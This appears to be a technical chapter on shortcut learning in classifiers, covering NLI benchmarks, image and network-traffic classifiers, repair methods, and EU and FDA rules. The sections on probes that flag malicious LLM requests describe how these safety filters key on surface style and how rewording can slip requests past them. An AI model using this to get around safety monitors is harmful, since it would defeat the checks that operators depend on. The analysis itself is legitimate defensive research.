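Models prompted without fine-tuning have done better overall. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. The older GPT-4 scored 65.1% on HANS and 80.1% on MNLI in *C2PO* (2025), but the prompts also differed, which may explain part of the gap. All these language models date from 2024 or earlier.

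A model's overall score on HANS can improve just because it answers "non-entailment" more often. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and pushed the model toward "non-entailment".

A reader can recover the per-class accuracies if a paper reports the share of pairs labelled "entailment". When half the pairs are entailed,

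accuracy on entailed pairs = overall accuracy + share labelled "entailment" − 0.5,

accuracy on non-entailed pairs = overall accuracy − share labelled "entailment" + 0.5.

Min and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT. It scored 52% on HANS and labelled 94.7% of the pairs "entailment", so it correctly classified about 97% of the entailed pairs and about 7% of the others.

### Deleting nouns and function words

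Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models, including several from 2026, by deleting whole classes of words. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

With three labels, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives an R of about 65. When all nouns were deleted, the systems that answered without first writing out their reasoning all kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. The same systems kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which has fewer simple cues because its writers had tried to fool strong models. The one model that reasoned first kept similar shares on both datasets, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

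The deletions also pushed the answers towards one label. When nouns were deleted, Muse Glimmer 30B gave a single label to 96–99% of the items in three datasets. This resembles the missingness bias of image classifiers.

To correct for the shift, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the altered items from that label's score on each item. Suppose the average scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are −0.5, −2.0 and −3.0, and one item scores −0.6, −2.1 and −1.5. The uncorrected answer is "entailment". After subtraction the scores are −0.1, −0.1 and 1.5, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". With the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its MNLI performance without nouns, up from 22%. Like the correction Sridhar and colleagues used for masked pictures, this one can also hide a real default class.

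A model might cope with missing words because it saw the test items during training. To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs based on text written after September 1, 2026. Some followed MNLI's style, while the others avoided its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", reversed the order for all seven models tested. They kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others.

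The reversal is strong evidence for shortcuts, because neither memory nor general fragility would produce it. However, the two styles also differed in length, and most pairs had a label from only one of the fourteen volunteers. When the cue-free pairs kept all their words, the models got 93% to 98% of them right, so they could do the task without the cues.

A model can perform well after part of its input is deleted even if it does not rely on a shortcut. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages that contained the evidence. A classifier given only the questions found no useful cue in their wording, so the models had probably already learned many of the answers.

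### Probes that flag malicious requests

Companies use safety filters to stop language models from acting on harmful requests. One type is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal features while the model stays unchanged. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmless requests in the Alpaca dataset from malicious ones in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. The table shows how four of the fourteen probes did on three other datasets.

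| Language model and malicious training set | Familiar data | Dolly (all benign) | HarmBench (all malicious) | AdvBench (all malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

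Wang and colleagues report accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points, but in their full results accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the benign dataset and by 56 to 99 points on the malicious ones.

Each of the three test sets contains only one class, so the accuracy on each set is the accuracy for that class. The 0.0% on HarmBench means that the probe labelled every malicious request "benign". It flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly requests, so it flagged harmless requests more often than malicious ones.

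### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to find the cues behind these results. In the first, they trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, and usually over 95%. The datasets therefore contain enough surface cues to separate the classes, though this does not prove that the probes used them.

The second experiment changed the correct label from "malicious" to "benign". GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with something harmless but kept the grammar and length. Probes trained on the original requests still labelled 63% to 92% of the harmless versions "malicious". GPT-4o then reworded some of these harmless versions, and the probes labelled 83% to 100% of the results "benign".

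These probes mostly made false alarms, while those in the table mostly missed malicious requests. Both results could come from a single rule that labels a request malicious if its style resembles that of the malicious training set, and benign otherwise. The rewording experiment leaves some doubt, because GPT-4o replaced the original style with its own, which the probes may have treated as a cue for "benign".

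The third experiment used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, so individual words also served as cues.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a request was harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the malicious requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed in much the same way on AdvBench, so choosing another layer would not have solved the problem.

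### Holding out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, trained probes to detect harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a language model, and compared two ways of testing them. Ordinary cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset.

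For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 99.6% with cross-validation and 91.2% with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation overstates performance because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could get the label right by recognising one of these sources. Fomin also found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets do not fully explain it.

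Fomin's accuracies on the single-class datasets are again per-class accuracies. Depending on the dataset, the Llama probe detected 42.8% to 98.9% of malicious prompts and correctly passed 82.6% to 99.6% of benign ones. It missed many attacks but did not label every prompt benign.

The result also depends on which datasets remain in the training set. When Fomin held out both datasets of plainly harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. An engineer who holds out only one of two very similar datasets will therefore overestimate how well the filter handles something new.

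Two off-the-shelf detectors of manipulated prompts made opposite errors on the same set of prompts. One flagged only 4.2% of the benign prompts but missed all of the plainly harmful requests. The other flagged nearly all of the harmful requests, but also 82.4% of the benign prompts.

### Coefficient retention

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can usually interpret these features more easily. He then measured how much of a feature's weight in the probe survived when each dataset was left out:

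r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

Here w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without the first dataset and 0.3 without the second. Its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on the second dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switches to favouring the other class when a dataset is left out.

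Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were in Gemma-3-27B. The result depends heavily on the threshold: Llama's figure rose from 14% to 56% as the threshold increased from 0.3 to 0.7.

Low retention is a reason to examine a feature, but it does not prove that the feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a kind of attack, a feature that correctly recognises that attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Fomin found that removing the 14 suspected features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. He therefore does not claim that these features caused the gap.

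### Shortcuts in encrypted network traffic

Network operators use classifiers to identify apps or malware from encrypted traffic. The classifiers cannot read the content, but they can use packet header fields such as addresses and timestamps. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 19 datasets for header fields that could act as shortcuts.

They ranked the fields by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much a field's value tells about the label beyond what chance would produce:

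AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E).

I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. E is the expected value of I when the labels are randomly shuffled, and each H is the uncertainty about the field or the label before the other is known. Correcting for E keeps a field from scoring high just because its values are unique. A serial number that differs for every packet identifies every label in the dataset, but it would do so equally well after shuffling, so its AMI is 0.

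Wang and colleagues then used their knowledge of network protocols to sort the suspicious fields into three groups:

- **Identifiers** include network addresses, port numbers and the name of the server. They can reveal how someone collected or labelled the data.
- **Absolute counters** include timestamps and the numbers that keep packets in order. Their leading digits often stay the same throughout a session, so a classifier can recognise the session. Differences between successive values are more useful, because they show things such as packet length.
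- **Environmental and technical fields** include the window size, which is the amount of data a device is ready to receive, and the checksum, which detects transmission errors. The window size changed greatly between a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one, even for the same apps.

The ranking examines one field at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that combines two fields. For example, if the label depends only on whether two random fields match, each field on its own has an AMI of about 0. A high AMI also doesn't prove that a field is a shortcut. The server's name may be a legitimate cue for identifying an app but a poor one for detecting malware, because attackers can change it.

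Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the fields by setting them to zero or random values and recording the accuracy of the neural network NetMamba and a decision tree. The table gives some of NetMamba's results.

| Fields set to zero | ISCXVPN2016 | SurfsharkVPN | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.2% | 39.1% |
| Addresses and ports | 83.1% | 94.1% | 28.7% |
| Server name | 88.6% | 97.8% | 37.9% |
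| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 88.4% | 85.7% | 41.4% |
| Window size | 89.0% | 96.0% | 40.6% |

Removing addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both NetMamba and the decision tree on all six datasets. Wang and colleagues say removing server names did the same, but zeroing them raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six. On SurfsharkVPN, removing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 10.5 points and the decision tree's by 1.4. A ranking based on the data alone could not have predicted this difference.

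The test traffic came from the same datasets as the training traffic, so a field that identified a particular server or session was still useful in the test. A fall in accuracy after removing the field does not mean that the classifier would do worse on another network. An engineer would have to train one classifier with the field and one without it, then compare them on traffic recorded elsewhere. The results also give only overall accuracy. For the ransomware data, counting the predicted labels would show whether the errors are spread over all ten classes or fall mostly into one.

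## Deciding on deployment, repairing the classifier and testing again

How much harm a one-sided rule does depends on which class is the default and how common the other class is in use. The detector of Ojha and colleagues, which caught 3.05% of latent-diffusion fakes and passed 99.61% of real pictures, looked like random guessing on a balanced test. On most websites fakes are a minority, and there the same detector looks good. If π is the share of fakes,

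accuracy = π × share of fakes caught + (1 − π) × share of real pictures passed.

The table shows what would happen if a website ran a million pictures through the detector.

| | 10% of pictures are fake | 1% of pictures are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 3,050 of 100,000 | 305 of 10,000 |
| Real pictures flagged | 3,510 of 900,000 | 3,861 of 990,000 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy of always answering "real" | 90.0% | 99.0% |
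| Share of passed pictures that are fake | 9.8% | 0.97% |

The detector misses 97% of the fakes in both columns, but its accuracy rises as fakes become rarer. Always answering "real" would be at least as accurate. When 10% of the pictures are fake, a picture the detector labels "real" still has a 9.8% chance of being fake, so the website learns almost nothing from that label.

### Which default does more harm

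A detector with the opposite default might catch 99.61% of fakes but pass only 3.05% of real pictures. Its accuracy would be 12.7% when 10% of the pictures are fake and 4.0% when 1% are. Nobody would deploy it, though it could still be the less harmful of the two. If a missed fake does C times as much harm as a false alarm, the opposite default does less harm whenever C is greater than (1 − π)/π, which is 9 at the 10% rate and 99 at the 1% rate. In medicine, where the choice may be between missing a cancer and asking a doctor to look at a scan again, a ratio above 9 is plausible.

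People also notice false alarms sooner than missed cases, because false alarms go to a doctor or moderator, while missed cases are mixed in with the correctly cleared ones. An operator whose classifier defaults to "healthy" or "safe" therefore has to look for missed cases, for example by having experts check a random sample of cleared cases. At 10% prevalence, 100 cases cleared by a classifier like this detector would include about ten positives, compared with about one if it caught 90% of positives. At 1% prevalence, the sample has to be much larger, because even the worse classifier would leave only about one positive per 100 cleared cases.

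Defaulting to "safe" is more dangerous when a classifier faces attackers, because they only have to remove whatever it recognises as malicious, and rewording a request may be enough. If the default is "malicious", they have to imitate something the classifier recognises as safe, which is harder unless the cue for "safe" is itself superficial.

### Restricting or rejecting the classifier

After a positive test, an organisation can restrict the classifier's use, let it abstain, repair it or reject it.

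A restriction can limit the inputs or how people use the answers. The skin-lesion classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested is safer to use on pictures without coloured patches, even though it raises many false alarms on them. It raised almost no false alarms on pictures with a patch, but it missed most cancers when a patch was beside them, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough reason to restrict it to those pictures.

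Restricting the answers means acting on one class and ignoring the default. The website could send flagged pictures to a moderator and treat those labelled "real" as unchecked. When 10% of pictures are fake, this is better than having no detector if a missed fake does more than 1.15 times as much harm as a false alarm. When 1% are fake, a missed fake must do more than 12.7 times as much harm.

Rejecting the classifier is the best option if it wouldn't be useful under any restriction and the organisation lacks the data to repair it. The COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx is an example because it was barely better than guessing on X-rays from every outside source.

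### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that can abstain passes difficult cases to a person. When a classifier lacks that option, base-rate reversion only moves its predictions towards the label frequencies of its training data. Kang and colleagues designed a loss function that makes this reversion lead to abstention instead.

Their network predicts a reward for every possible action instead of a probability for every class. Naming the correct class earns 1 point, naming a wrong class loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. The network learns to predict these rewards by minimising its squared error, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If a class has probability *p*, naming it earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%.

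On an unfamiliar input, the network's reward predictions drift towards the average rewards in the training data. With ten equally common classes, choosing any one class earns 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −3.5 on average, so the network abstains. Kang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. The network abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, while a standard classifier never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the gap between them grew as the data changed, with the standard classifier earning less.

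The right penalty depends on the label frequencies. If 95% of the training scans are benign, answering "benign" every time earns an average of 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75, more than abstaining does. Reversion would then lead the network to label unfamiliar scans benign. To get it to abstain instead, the developers could raise the penalty above 0.95/0.05 = 19 or train the network on equal numbers of each class.

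The method also fails when an unfamiliar input activates the network's features strongly. Kang and colleagues found this with adversarial pictures of handwritten digits, which moved the predictions away from the constant answer. Another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, drifted towards its constant answer when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained scattered bright and dark pixels. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

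A one-sided rule is a more basic problem, because it can cause errors even on inputs that resemble the training data. If the oak and ash classifier has learned "chart means oak, anything else is ash", an oak picture without a chart looks like an ordinary ash picture, and the predicted reward for "ash" will be close to 1. Training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each species might not help, since the ash classifier could learn to answer "yes" whenever there is no chart. An engineer should therefore repeat the removal test on any classifier that can abstain and count the abstentions separately for each class.

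### Balancing the groups or swapping the backgrounds

Most repairs aim to make the shortcut useless during training. Group-balanced retraining does this with existing data. Developers divide the training examples into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and retrain the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

This needs examples in every group. The usual training set of waterbirds and landbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) compared several repairs with and without these 240 exceptions. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group it classified worst.

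| Training | With the exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group-balanced retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Group-balanced retraining worked well when the data included exceptions to the shortcut, but it did worse than ordinary training when there were none. This matters for one-sided rules because training is most likely to produce them when the shortcut has no exceptions.

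Background swapping creates the missing combinations. Roder and Schweighofer marked the birds in 287 pictures on a coarse grid and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. A generative network then filled the holes where the birds had been. During training, the program changed each bird's size, position and angle and pasted it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

The quality of the fill made little difference. Using each picture's average colour lowered results by only about two points. Errors in outlining the birds mattered more. Results fell sharply when the outlines left out parts of the bird, probably because those parts stayed in the background and ended up in pictures with the other label. Outlines that covered too much did little harm.

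The gains varied with the data. On artificial pictures of four kinds of vehicle, accuracy on the worst group rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. In the easiest of six tests with dog breeds, it stayed at about 89%, because ordinary training already did well. Generic ways of varying the training pictures, such as blending two pictures or changing their colours, lowered accuracy on the worst group in all these tests.

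Swapping backgrounds helps only with cues outside the object. For the oak and ash pictures, it could make the chart and the white paper useless as cues, but the pressed leaves would still be brown and would keep any difference in sharpness.

### Learning from a specialist teacher

A shortcut that covers the whole image needs another kind of repair. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) used distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. They trained the teacher on a fifth of the data, selected to be free of the shortcut, and the student on the rest, where the shortcut was correlated with the label. They attached small classifiers to the inner layers of both networks, and the student's loss included a penalty for differing from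 the teacher at each of these layers.

They planted three shortcuts in chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square that moved. They then measured sensitivity with and without the shortcut. When every positive X-ray in training had the noise or the fixed square and no negative one did, a network trained in the ordinary way detected every positive case with the shortcut and none without it. This gap of 100 points is what a one-sided rule would produce.

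The next table shows the gaps, in percentage points, when the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images. It includes two well-known repairs. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified.

| Images and shortcut | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | JTT | Specialist teacher |
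|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 37.2 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 91.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 8.9 |
| X-rays, moving square | 79.1 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| Skin, noise | 95.9 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 7.7 |
| Skin, fixed square | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 10.0 |
| Skin, moving square | 70.3 | 47.7 | 50.5 | 5.2 |

The teacher helped in every case, while the other two repairs often made almost no difference. Boland and colleagues used standard settings for those two methods, so careful tuning might have improved them. The student also outperformed both methods when the images contained two shortcuts at once, one for each class.

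Imitating only the teacher's final answers was much less effective. When the X-rays contained a perfectly correlated fixed square, this left a gap of 66.2 points, compared with 7.9 when the student also imitated the teacher's inner layers. A teacher trained on 5% of the data, or 56 skin photographs, still reduced the gap substantially.

A network trained without shortcuts had a gap of 40.9 points between skin photographs with and without noise. It cannot have learned the noise as a shortcut, so the noise must affect its predictions in some other way, such as by hiding detail. A gap after a repair is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the gap of a classifier trained without shortcuts.

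The method mainly requires a set of images known to be free of the shortcut, and selecting them requires knowing the shortcut. If the teacher's images share another, unsuspected shortcut, the student can learn it from both the images and the teacher. An engineer should also test the teacher by itself, because if it does as well as the student, the larger dataset hasn't improved performance.

### Training with explanations

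People can also mark the relevant part of each image. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four ways of using such markings in experiments with clothing pasted onto photographs. One added training images that showed only the clothing, and another discouraged confident predictions on images with the clothing removed. The other two penalised the network if its attribution maps highlighted anything other than the clothing.

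Adding clothing-only versions worked best, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on test images where the shortcut no longer matched the label. Constraining the maps raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though it increased the share of a map's importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. Showing a customer the maps from before and after such a repair would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

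Even these gains are probably overestimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts. The clothing-only versions helped most with coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with a colour cast, which also covers the clothing. Discouraging confidence when the clothing was missing was the least reliable of the four methods and often made the network worse at recognising the clothing, although it seems a direct remedy for a default class.

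In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) address networks that have learned too few cues for a class. Their method, which needs no markings, finds the regions whose removal shifts the prediction most towards a similar class, weakens them, and trains the network to still give the original label. They report accuracy gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

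This should work for the class that a one-sided rule recognises. If the search finds the chart, the network has to learn another way to recognise oak. The method helps little with the default class, because removing part of an ash picture would not change the prediction. That class needs examples with the other class's cue added, like the counterexamples that weakened the automobile marker.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

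Real datasets usually contain several shortcuts, and a repair aimed at one can increase reliance on the others. Researchers showed this with pictures of city cars and country cars, each on a city or country background beside a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object usually matched the type of car. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both matched the other type of car.

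| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Altering both cues in training | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

After one pass, JTT reduced the effect of the background but increased that of the object. After two passes, it did the opposite. An engineer who tested only the background would have called the first repair a success and the second a failure.

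A calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose that the background and the object each match the label in 95% of pictures, independently of each other, and that the first network follows the background. It then misclassifies the 5% of pictures with the wrong background. If these are weighted 100 times as heavily when training the second network, as in this experiment, the background matches the label in only 16% of the weighted data. The object still matches in 95%, so it is now the better shortcut. Gradient starvation can add to the effect, because the background no longer suppresses learning of the object.

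The last row shows that a repair can succeed if the engineers know both shortcuts. The researchers trained the network on pictures with altered backgrounds and pictures with altered objects, and gave it a separate last layer for each kind of change. Retraining only the last layers was much less effective and left a drop of 43.3 points when both cues were wrong.

The first row also shows why redundant cues need testing together. When both cues were wrong, accuracy fell by far more than the sum of the drops when each was wrong alone.

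### Testing the repaired classifier

After a repair, the engineer has to repeat the test for every suspected cue, including those that had little effect the first time. For example, if the engineer edits the oak and ash pictures so that half of each class has a chart, then trains a new classifier, the chart's removal effect on oak might fall from 95.5 points to 1 while the background's rises from 1 point to 60. The new classifier would still be one-sided, but it would rely on the white paper background instead of the chart. The second round should also test combinations of cues and include insertion tests on the default class.

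The second test should use different edits from those used in the repair, because a network trained on thousands of pasted birds may handle pasted birds well but fail on real photographs of waterbirds on land. The exact form of the cue also matters. A translucent line of Chinese characters across ImageNet photographs lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.6 points, while another line of Chinese characters lowered it by 6.1 points and a line of Japanese by 2.7. Retesting with only the Japanese text would have missed most of the problem.

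It also helps to set aside fresh test pictures for the final decision, because an engineer who repairs and retests several times on the same pictures will gradually select a classifier that suits those pictures. The engineer should write down the limits before the last test, for example that no insertion effect may exceed 5 points and that accuracy on each class must stay above a stated minimum. Later updates call for another round of testing, since a single pass through biased data was enough to shift Park and colleagues' networks towards a shortcut.

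### Legal requirements in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as safety components of critical infrastructure, software that sorts job applications, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Whether a classifier counts as high-risk therefore depends mainly on its use.

Lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which received the Council's final approval in June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from these dates:

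- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The high-risk rules therefore do not yet apply in December 2026. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and changed little of substance.

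Article 15 of the Act, as published in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It does not require perturbation tests or class-by-class results from them. More detailed requirements could come from harmonised standards, since a system that meets them is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

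The rules for medical classifiers could change again. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of the medical device rules could take these devices out of the AI Act.

### Requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many diagnostic classifiers. Boland and colleagues summarise FDA documents from 2023, under which developers explain their performance measures and how these protect patients. Developers also describe how they will deal with newly discovered biases and tell users about possible ones. For many systems, they must show that the new system is about as safe as existing ones for the same task.

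This summary mentions no requirement for per-class perturbation results. The documents are three years old, so a manufacturer has to check the FDA's current guidance before applying. A hospital can make its purchase conditional on receiving the counts for each class before and after each perturbation, along with the counts from the controls.
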